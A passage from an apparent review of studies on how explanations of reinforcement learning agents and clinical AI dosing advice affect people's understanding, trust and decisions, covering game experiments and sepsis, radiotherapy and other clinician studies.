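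People learned different things from the two explanations. Most of those who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score had seen bars, while most of those who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die had seen maps.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that people with both explanations could see four rows of saliency maps, while people with maps alone saw one. This complicates the result, because the group that did best had more map information as well as the bars. People who saw the bars also reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only maps.

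People's accuracy at predicting the agent's next action varied widely between decisions, which the averages don't show. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain. At several others, the agent's action was so unexpected that no group did better than guessing. Bars seemed to help most in the three situations with an enemy tank, which the agent ignored whenever it had another enemy to attack. Many people without bars expected the agent to protect its friends from the tank. A developer should therefore look at the results for each situation, especially the surprising ones, as well as the average.

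### Adding explanations to policy summaries

HIGHLIGHTS clips show an agent in situations where its choice matters, but not the reasons for the choice. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could supply those reasons. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for the ordinary score, one only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for getting caught by a ghost. The 133 participants saw either typical moments of play or the more varied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps.

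Participants described each agent's strategy and picked the objects that mattered most to it. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus for each correct answer. This choice served as the measure of appropriate trust, and it is better than a rating because a choice can be wrong.

Without saliency maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips got an average of 2.1 of the three comparisons right, while those who saw typical moments got 1.6, hardly better than the 1.5 expected from guessing. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips also helped people identify the important objects. Saliency maps made no significant difference to either task. Adding them to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips seemed to improve people's written descriptions of strategy, but this could have been chance. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. One participant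 didn't know whether it was better for an agent to look around the whole board or to focus on a small area.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced the maps with reward bars. It reports one study with a simulated car on a highway and another with Pac-Man. After excluding people who failed an attention question or finished too quickly, the studies had 127 and 159 participants. Participants saw either situations selected by HIGHLIGHTS or typical ones, with or without bars. They then compared two rewards, such as those for driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and judged which one an agent valued more or whether it valued both equally.

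Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only when people didn't have bars. Overall, people with bars did no better with HIGHLIGHTS than with typical situations. Septon and colleagues suggest that combining HIGHLIGHTS with bars helps when an agent's preferences are close in strength. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw the combination got 55% right, compared with 44% for people who saw typical situations with bars. But the evidence for the combination is weak, because the margins of error overlap and this was only one of several agents.

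The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the bars, because people with bars saw still pictures while people without them watched videos. The pictures gave people more time to study each situation but didn't show what happened next. People with bars performed better but were no more satisfied or confident than people who saw only the clips, so a survey would have missed most of the benefit.

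### Naming the agent's goal

Towers and colleagues gave 100 people a harder question. They trained four Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. In each question, they saw one moment of play and an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

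| What participants saw | Goals identified | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the next action almost as well as the video, but they identified far fewer goals from the next action. When they were "very confident" after reading it, they were right only 21% of the time. Confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy only for the video.

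The reward forecast did better than guessing mainly because of one goal. Only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign, and they got 50.5% of those questions right. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. The next-action explanation has a similar problem. People shown the next action identified the survival goal 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" for 36% of all next-action questions, so they would have got about that share of the survival questions right without learning anything.

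The study had no group without an explanation, although the description of the next action is close to the minimal control that Gyevnar and Towers suggest. Towers and colleagues also regret asking only four questions per explanation and having no attention checks after the introduction. These faults make the exact percentages less reliable, but they are unlikely to explain why the video did better than everything else.

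### Working with an agent in real time

People who understand an agent may still work no better with it. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested this in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, using Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook together in one kitchen. One part of the agent's policy chooses a task, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries it out. The explanations only announced the chosen task. In early trials, constant messages overwhelmed people, so the final system spaced messages at least six seconds apart and sent them only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way.

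The 38 participants played four 80-second sessions. Fourteen had no explanations, 14 read them and 10 heard them. People without explanations scored 125.0 points on average, and people with them scored 114.2. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136), and the study was too small to detect a moderate effect. Still, the plausible range for the effect of explanations, calculated from the reported figures, runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit is unlikely for players like these.

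Scores rose by 11.2 points per session for people who heard the messages, 8.0 for those who read them and 5.4 for those who had none. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster, but this difference was not significant either. Because the groups finished at a similar level, those who improved faster probably started lower, so the messages may have been a distraction at first. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until later sessions. Almost all the participants were experienced gamers, who may have needed little help. The messages also described what the agent was doing but rarely why.

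### Why the results conflict

Saliency maps helped somewhat in Anderson and colleagues' experiment, little in Huber and colleagues' and not at all in Towers and colleagues'. Huber and colleagues suggest that maps are hard to follow in video, whereas Anderson and colleagues used still pictures, and point out that Anderson and colleagues had, in effect, already chosen meaningful situations to explain. The task also matters. SARFA maps helped chess players solve puzzles because they highlighted the pieces that mattered to a good move. In Pac-Man, agents with different goals may all respond to the same nearby ghost, so highlighting the ghost doesn't reveal an agent's goal.

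The task also explains much of the success of reward bars in Septon and colleagues' studies. Participants had to say which reward an agent valued more, and the bars showed almost exactly that, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Anderson and colleagues' participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier bars to a new situation, which is much harder.

HIGHLIGHTS worked in Pac-Man but not on the highway. Septon and colleagues' more convincing explanation is that the cars had only a limited range of behaviour, so typical moments revealed about as much as important ones. Their other suggestion, that the bars were the reason, can't be right, because HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference on the highway even for people who saw no bars.

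### What games can show about hospitals

In games, researchers can know the true reward, train a deliberately bad agent and give everyone the same decisions, which would be impossible with patients. Games are therefore useful for finding out when an explanation fails. If people can't identify which of four goals an agent has in Pac-Man, there is little reason to expect the same kind of explanation to reveal the goal of a treatment policy.

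Success in a game is weaker evidence. Anderson and colleagues' agent had four actions, and its bars filled much of the screen. A policy with the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations and the same six kinds of reward would need 150 bars. Participants in a game also lose at most a small bonus for a mistake, and they can often rely on what they know about how to play.

Doctors have far more relevant knowledge than most study participants. Of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Medical knowledge could help doctors reject a bad explanation, but it could also lead them to assume that the policy shares their aims, as people in Towers and colleagues' study tended to assume that Pac-Man wanted to survive.

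The finding that ratings are a poor guide to performance is the most likely to carry over to other settings, because it appeared with different explanations in different games, and Nagendran and colleagues found something similar among doctors. The ranking of explanation types is much less likely to carry over. Septon and colleagues found that the value of HIGHLIGHTS changed from one game to another, even though they asked much the same question each time.

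## What happened when clinicians were given explanations

Because nobody knows the best dose in sepsis, studies with doctors mostly measure whether an explanation changes what they prescribe. Of the three main experiments of this kind, two used advice from the AI Clinician, and the third used invented advice so that some of it could be dangerous.

### One policy, four displays

In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system to treat four patients while thinking aloud. Fifteen were senior doctors, and the others were fellows or advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners). For each patient, they chose whether to increase, reduce or leave alone the fluid, and did the same for the vasopressor. The patients came in random order, but everybody saw the displays in this order:

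1. No advice.
2. A sentence giving the recommended doses.
3. A recommendation with an attribution chart. The chart showed the five measurements that contributed most to the system's classification of the patient, and how far each was from average.
4. A recommendation with a chart of alternative treatments. The chart ranked five treatments by Q-value and used colour to show how often clinicians had given each one to similar patients.

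On seven-point scales, participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the attribution chart than as text alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. The chart of alternatives was not significantly better than text on either scale. The displays made no significant difference to how confident participants said they were in their own decisions.

Participants also rated the cases about a point more difficult when they saw the chart of alternatives than when they had no advice. One doctor had assumed a recommendation depended on the pressure in the large veins near the heart. The attribution chart listed a kidney measurement instead, and the doctor spent some effort guessing where the advice had come from.

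The displays had little effect on decisions. Participants chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with each of the three displays that gave advice, and 33% of the time before seeing any. Each display covered only 24 decisions, so the difference is roughly ten matches versus eight. The margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The displays also came in a fixed order, and participants saw the charts only after some practice with the system, which may explain part of the improvement in ratings.

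Some of the matches were also coincidences. The researchers picked patients for whom the AI's advice differed from what past clinicians had usually done. But for two of the four patients, most of the study's senior doctors chose what the AI advised without seeing its advice, so a doctor could agree with the AI without paying it any attention.

The advice may have unsettled some people without persuading them. Without advice, 63% of decisions matched the senior doctors' majority choice, compared with 50% with advice. But only six of the 36 advised decisions that departed from the majority fully matched the AI's advice. These differences were not statistically significant either.

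### Taking part of the advice

The recordings of participants thinking aloud were more informative than the agreement rates. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the three recommendations they saw:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own decision every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted parts of the advice and rejected, changed or delayed the rest |
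| Consider | 3 | Followed a recommendation completely or not at all |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

The clinicians who negotiated made 36 decisions with advice. In 14, they agreed with the AI about fluid or the vasopressor, but not both. Others changed the timing. One doctor did not object to a small dose of vasopressor but would have given fluid first and added the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond.

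This is sensible medicine, but the policy's estimates no longer apply. A doctor who gives the recommended vasopressor but not the fluid has chosen a different one of the AI Clinician's 25 actions, whose Q-value may be much higher or lower. The chart of alternatives shows that value only if the new combination is among its five. No Q-value covers giving fluid now and deciding about the vasopressor in two hours, because the policy works in four-hour steps.

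Clinicians in this group were more willing to accept advice they disagreed with when the patient seemed stable. One would have tried fluid but was comfortable following a recommendation for a vasopressor, calling the choice "a coin toss". The group rated the advice 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 2.8 for everyone else. Seniority did not seem to predict which group a clinician belonged to. Both clinicians who always accepted something were senior doctors.

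The chart of alternatives changed some clinicians' minds, though not always because of the Q-values. One doctor wanted to restart a vasopressor, saw that very few clinicians had done so for similar patients, and gave fluid instead. Three others worried that showing popular choices would steer inexperienced clinicians towards common mistakes. Because the chart combined the policy's estimates with other clinicians' choices, the study can't show which was more persuasive.

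### Adding reasons did not change doses further

Nagendran and colleagues tested a larger group in 2023 and asked for exact doses. Their 86 intensive care doctors worked at a computer, each prescribing fluid and vasopressor for the next hour for 12 patients after four practice cases. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses:

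| Extra information | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant with the AI's advice, but not with other doctors' doses. The figures count differences in either direction, and any two groups of doctors will differ somewhat by chance, so the advice did not cause the whole 90 ml difference. Comparing the last two rows is more useful and shows no sign that the explanation added anything. Doctors spent about 83 seconds on each patient, both with the explanation and with no extra information.

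The explanation was weak. It listed five measurements, as is usual for feature attribution, but chose them in an unusual way. The AI Clinician assigns each patient to the group whose average measurements are most similar to the patient's, and the explanation showed the five measurements closest to that group's average.

A measurement can be very close to a group's average without having much to do with the treatment. Suppose a group's average potassium level is 4.1 and its average blood pressure is 58, and a patient has a potassium level of 4.1 and a blood pressure of 50. Potassium would rank above blood pressure, even though a level of 4.1 is normal and would fit many of the other 749 groups equally well. This would help explain why several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

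Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Neither these ratings nor their attitudes to AI predicted how closely they followed its advice. Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanation had no effect. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded every doctor who could be persuaded, the explanation may have been too basic, or doctors may have settled early into a habit of using or ignoring it. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons, and it tested only one kind of explanation. It also can't show whether the changes in dose would have helped patients.

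Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the extra information suggested a lower dose than they would otherwise have given. They varied more when it suggested a higher dose, presumably because only some doctors followed it. This may matter to hospitals that hope to make care more consistent.

### Dangerous advice on a simulated ward

Doctors may behave differently at a bedside than at a computer. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues built a mock intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart, and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribing doses for the next hour and saying whether they wanted a second opinion. They then saw the AI's recommendation on a screen and answered again. Finally, the researchers asked whether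 they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The researchers had invented all the advice. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which involved extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to dramatically increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, to give doctors some trust in the system.

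| | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor would stop it or wanted a second opinion | Not reported | 92% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |

The paper's abstract reports a more favourable comparison, in which clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice. The 92% includes cases where doctors did not stop the advice but wanted a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the colleague would most likely have rejected it, which is reasonable for such extreme doses, but nobody tested this. The 29% leaves out requests for a second opinion. Including them would raise it to at least 36%, because doctors wanted a second opinion in that share of safe cases. The fair comparison is therefore 83% with 29%, which excludes these requests from both figures.

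That is still a large difference, and it shows that doctors can recognise most extreme errors. But they would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead, and in six of those cases they didn't ask for help either. On a real ward, most advice would presumably be safe, so doctors would spend more effort stopping safe advice than unsafe advice. Suppose that 100 of every 2,000 recommendations are unsafe and that doctors behave as they did in the experiment:

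unsafe advice stopped: 0.83 × 100 = 83

unsafe advice let through: 100 − 83 = 17

safe advice stopped: 0.29 × 1,900 = 551

Nearly nine in ten of the recommendations that doctors stopped would be safe. Some of those decisions would still be right, because "safe" here only means that the dose was not extreme, and the doctor may have had a better one in mind. Doctors might also stop advice at different rates in practice. A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, which could have made them suspicious, and a long run of good advice could make them less careful. Errors on a ward would often be harder to spot than the extreme doses in the experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that using such doses may have made doctors look better at stopping bad advice than they are.

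Doctors who stopped a recommendation could still be influenced by it. On the scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned, so even a small influence could change the dose substantially. For example, a doctor who plans a vasopressor dose of 0.1 and moves a tenth of the way towards a recommended 0.9 will give 0.18, nearly twice the planned amount. On average, vasopressor doses changed by 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. However, the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have caught some of these changes.

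Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). With these requests included, the two groups stopped or questioned unsafe advice at similar rates. The system may therefore be less safe when junior doctors use it on a night shift with no senior colleague available.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, dropped their objections and let the unsafe recommendation go ahead. Two doctors are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but on a real ward the nurse might be a trusted colleague rather than a stranger reading from a script.

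### Where doctors looked

The AI's screen also showed four explanations, one in each corner. To find out whether doctors used them, the researchers fitted participants with glasses that tracked their eyes. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the 19 doctors for whom the glasses worked well enough. The last column of this table compares how long doctors looked at each explanation with what its size alone would predict:

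| Explanation | Time spent looking, relative to chance |
|---|---|
| A description of how far the recommended dose's Q-value was above the alternatives | 4.2 times |
| The predicted change in short-term risk of death after a change in dose | 5.3 times |
| The five inputs that contributed most to the recommendation | 3.3 times |
| The three past cases with the most influence on training | 6.1 times |

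Doctors looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, making an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Each explanation drew about 75 fixations with safe advice and 94 with unsafe advice, a 25% increase that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not appear to "rescue" doctors from unsafe advice. But they calculated afterwards that the study was too small to detect this kind of difference in fixations, so the result doesn't show that doctors ignored the explanations when they needed them.

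Doctors also didn't look back at the patient's chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice. They may not have needed to, since they had just examined the patient and the doses were extreme.

A more basic problem is that the explanations for each patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The researchers kept them the same to avoid adding another variable, and they list this as a limitation. Doctors therefore could not use the explanations to tell safe advice from unsafe.

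Unlike the explanations in the simulated ward, a real one might expose a bad recommendation. If the made-up dosing policy recommended fluid for an overloaded patient because the record wrongly described the patient as dry, an accurate explanation would show that the recommendation assumes there is no overload, and a doctor who had examined the patient would see the mistake. If a software fault instead displayed fluid in place of the vasopressor, the Q-values would show the vasopressor scoring 50 points higher. The simulated ward offered neither kind of clue, so it could not test whether a good explanation exposes a bad recommendation. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a design that could, pairing both safe and unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

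The study provided more evidence that the attention doctors give an explanation is not a measure of its usefulness. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall but the past cases only 1.4, even though they looked at the past cases longest relative to their size. The past cases contained the most text, so they probably took longer to read. For each of the four explanations, doctors who rated it higher did not look at it more.

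The sample was also less experienced than the full group, with six senior doctors out of 19 (32%), compared with 55% of all 38. All four explanations were on the screen together, so the experiment can't show what effect each would have had alone.

### Advice on radiotherapy doses

The clearest comparable study outside sepsis is *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025). It used a reinforcement learning system that recommends how much radiation to give a cancer patient in the remaining sessions, based partly on the patient's response so far. Nine clinicians made decisions about eight patients with lung cancer, and eight made decisions about nine patients with liver cancer, for a total of 72 decisions per disease. The clinicians first chose a dose without help. They then saw the recommendation and a chart showing,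 for every possible dose, the predicted trade-off between controlling the tumour and harming healthy tissue. The display also showed the uncertainty in these predictions and how the patient compared with others.

Clinicians changed their dose in 57% of the lung cases and 47% of the liver cases. When they did, they usually moved towards the recommendation, and they moved more when it was further from their original choice. They agreed with one another slightly more after seeing the recommendations. Two clinicians changed none of their lung decisions. One of them wrote that several major trials had found no benefit from higher doses, which made it "hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". The same clinician did change some liver decisions, so the objection was to the use of AI in the lung cases.

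In their written comments, some clinicians described using the explanation without following the recommendation. They studied the trade-off chart and chose their own dose, often to lower the risk of complications. This resembles the negotiation in the sepsis study, except that the chart covered every dose a clinician might choose instead of five. Such a chart would be harder to produce for a sepsis policy, because the policy's actions combine two drugs and their outcomes depend on many later decisions.

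Radiotherapy clinicians followed a recommendation more closely when they said they trusted it, with correlations of 0.59 for lung cancer and 0.70 for liver cancer. Ratings did not predict behaviour in the two sepsis studies, but their timing may explain the difference. The sepsis doctors rated the explanations only after the whole experiment, while the radiotherapy clinicians rated each recommendation as they decided whether to follow it. Someone who already agrees with a dose will naturally say they trust the advice to give it.

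Niraula and colleagues always showed the recommendation with the charts, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. They suggest that the changes improved decisions overall, but their evidence is a score calculated from the system's own predictions. For lung cancer, the average score rose slightly but the median fell. The patients also came from the data used to develop the system, so its predictions were probably more accurate than they would be for new patients.

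### Why doctors turned advice down

Doctors in the sepsis studies gave fairly consistent reasons for rejecting advice, and many of these had little to do with the quality of the explanation.

The most common was that the system lacked information available at the bedside. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues said they would want to examine the patient before deciding. For example, they might raise the patient's legs, which briefly returns blood to the heart and shows whether more fluid would help, or look at the heart with ultrasound. One doctor said it was unfair to expect an algorithm to match a decision based on better data. Others wanted to know how ill the patient looked. This is a good reason for caution, and a more detailed account of the policy's calculations would not remove it. (The participants couldn't examine anyone either, because they saw only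 records, so the study probably understates how much doctors would rely on their own examination.)

Some doses made no sense to clinicians. The AI Clinician's third level of fluid, out of five, was 75 ml over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her". Usual guidance for a patient with sepsis and low blood pressure is to start with about 30 ml per kilogram, or 2,100 ml for someone who weighs 70 kg. The doses were low because the developers set the levels so that each contained a similar number of records, and in most four-hour periods patients had received little fluid. A doctor who doesn't know this will reasonably suspect that the dose is a mistake.

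The four-hour steps caused a similar problem. Clinicians found them acceptable for stable patients, but several would not commit to a risky treatment for that long. They preferred to give some fluid and check its effect within an hour or two.

Many doctors rejected advice because it departed from guidelines. Eight of the 24 expected the AI to follow the standard order of treatment, which is fluid first and then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. One dismissed a recommendation to start with a vasopressor because "we never jump straight to vasopressors". This objection is harder to judge, because a policy that always repeated the guidelines would be pointless, and Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that earlier vasopressors could help. The AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors could reflect a useful discovery or an error in the data, and the recommendation alone gave the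 doctor no way to tell which.

Five clinicians also compared the advice with their own habits, and some assumed the AI had learned from doctors less skilled than themselves. This let them dismiss the advice whether it was unusual or conventional.

Explanations sometimes added to clinicians' doubts. One clinician could not see why a low kidney reading should lead to fluid rather than a vasopressor, and decided against the advice. The attribution chart could not have resolved this, because it explained only how the system had classified the patient. Developers hope that a policy will find patterns doctors have missed. Nagendran and colleagues point out that, even with a better chart, doctors would find those patterns the least convincing if they judged an explanation by whether it fit what they already knew.

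Several clinicians said their trust would depend on evidence they read before using the system, such as a trial in a major journal showing that it improved outcomes. An explanation of a single dose cannot provide this evidence. The 86 doctors in the dosing experiment rated evidence from randomised trials as slightly more important than observational evidence (3.33 against 3.01 out of 5).

These objections affect whether hospitals use such systems. In 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote that no hospital had adopted the sepsis treatment systems they reviewed, because of concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts make decisions. Partly for this reason, their study tested other kinds of information as well as recommendations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians discussed a sepsis case and were sceptical about AI advice on routine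 steps, such as the first dose of fluid. They were more open to it for later decisions about fluid and vasopressors, often provided they trusted the data. Five clinicians are too few to be conclusive, but their responses suggest that doctors object less when no standard procedure exists.

Newer policies may meet the same resistance. *Optimal vasopressin initiation in septic shock* describes a policy that would start the drug vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. If doctors reject advice mainly because it is unusual, they would have reason to reject this policy's advice for more than half of their patients.

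It is also unclear how much of the resistance is to the treatment and how much is to a machine recommending it. A trial listed on Syfrah could help separate the two. Participants read short case descriptions, each with a treatment recommendation from either an AI system or the clinician in the case, without knowing which. The listing gives May 2026 as the completion date.

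## Helping people follow good advice and reject bad advice

Doctors are sometimes right to reject a policy's advice, so a hospital that tries only to raise acceptance will raise acceptance of bad advice too. The hospital needs doctors to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Developers usually hope that explanations will achieve this, but most of the evidence comes from AI that answers a question or recommends a single treatment, not from policies learned by reinforcement learning.

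### Why explanations can raise trust without improving judgement

People may trust an AI more simply because its answer comes with an explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check an AI's answers about a document. When participants also saw an explanation written by a language model, they trusted the AI more, relied on it more and were worse at spotting its errors than people who had only the document. They didn't trust the explanation any more than the document. Showing passages from the document instead of an explanation reduced reliance on the AI.

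Checking an explanation also takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely think through each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI. A doctor whose rule is "it's usually right about fluid" may never read the part of the explanation that would have revealed a mistake.

Some explanations give people nothing to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes this easy. In the made-up dosing policy, a doctor at the bedside can verify that the patient is dry, as recorded, but not that fluid is worth 80 points.

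Other results are more encouraging. *When Do XAI Methods Work* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 340 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI when tasks were difficult, and checking the explanation took less effort than working out the answer unaided, but not when tasks were easy. The team's fuller account, *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (2023), covers five studies with 731 people in all, including the work on task difficulty. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to check and how much people earned for a correct answer.

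Both sides agree that explanations work by making advice easier to check, and they differ mainly on how often that is possible. For sepsis, Fok seems right to be pessimistic about checking the dose as a whole, since perhaps nobody knows which dose is best. But a doctor can still check particular assumptions behind it, and an explanation that shows which assumption is most likely to be wrong could save a long search through the record.

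### Experiments with other kinds of AI advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Experts had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Without advice, clinicians averaged 0.357. With advice, they averaged:

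| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo: a statement that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four influential items from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules of thumb, such as a sedating drug for insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations brought clinicians who saw wrong advice back up to 0.357. Those shown the list of influential items scored lowest, and only their score was significantly below the score without advice. But the differences between explanations were not significant, so the study is weak evidence that the list made wrong advice more harmful. The placebo made no significant difference either, which counts against the idea that any explanation persuades just by being there. However, the placebo was one dull sentence, so it is a poor test of what a fluent paragraph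 might do.

Clinicians mostly didn't follow the advice. They averaged 0.384, where following every correct recommendation would have scored 1. Wrong advice still lowered their scores, but not their confidence.

Doctors may also never look at an explanation. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals decided whether patients in 12 written cases could switch from an antibiotic drip to tablets. When the AI's explanations were available, the clinicians used them only 9% of the time. They could still recognise and ignore wrong advice, presumably from their own knowledge. When the advice changed their decisions, it made them more reluctant to switch.

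Average results can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate a fetus's age from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation. The second improvement was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit. Explanations made the clinicians more confident but not significantly more reliant on the model, whose average error was only 9.4 days.

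*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured responses to good and bad advice separately. Explanations led people to follow more of the correct advice, 74.6% compared with 69.9% without them. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At these rates, explanations would improve the overall score whenever the advice was right more than about a third of the time, even though people had become no better at telling good advice from bad.

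### What the reviews found

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often, but in two others, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice. Only three of the 45 studies were about prescribing, and only two took place in real clinical practice.

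*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles about tasks with a right answer. People who had AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile. They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations, enough to move an average person to about the 54th percentile. In the most reliable studies, the gain from adding explanations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice itself. The kind of explanation made no significant difference.

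*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a larger analysis, covering 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI did together. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. These results give little guidance for treating sepsis, because nobody knows whether the doctor or the policy is better.

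*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same experiments and found a possible reason for the disappointing results. Few of the experiments gave participants the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, the human–AI combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they had both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 standard deviations better.

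This fits the view that explanations help people who can check them, since people who get feedback can learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. But the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.48, and no experiment compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

### Other ways to improve reliance

One alternative is to ask doctors for their own decision before showing them the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting a suggestion. These reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but people liked the most effective ones least. The medical evidence is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians resisted wrong diagnoses better when they decided first, but one study in Jackson and colleagues' review found better overall performance when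 the advice came first. Both findings could be right, because people tend to follow advice more when they see it first, which helps when the advice is usually good.

Deciding first also takes time. If it adds 30 seconds to each decision, a unit with 20 patients and six decisions per patient per day would spend an extra hour a day. Asking for a decision first only when patients have low blood pressure, which accounts for 28% of decisions in the made-up policy, would take about 17 minutes a day and cover the cases where the choice of drug matters most.

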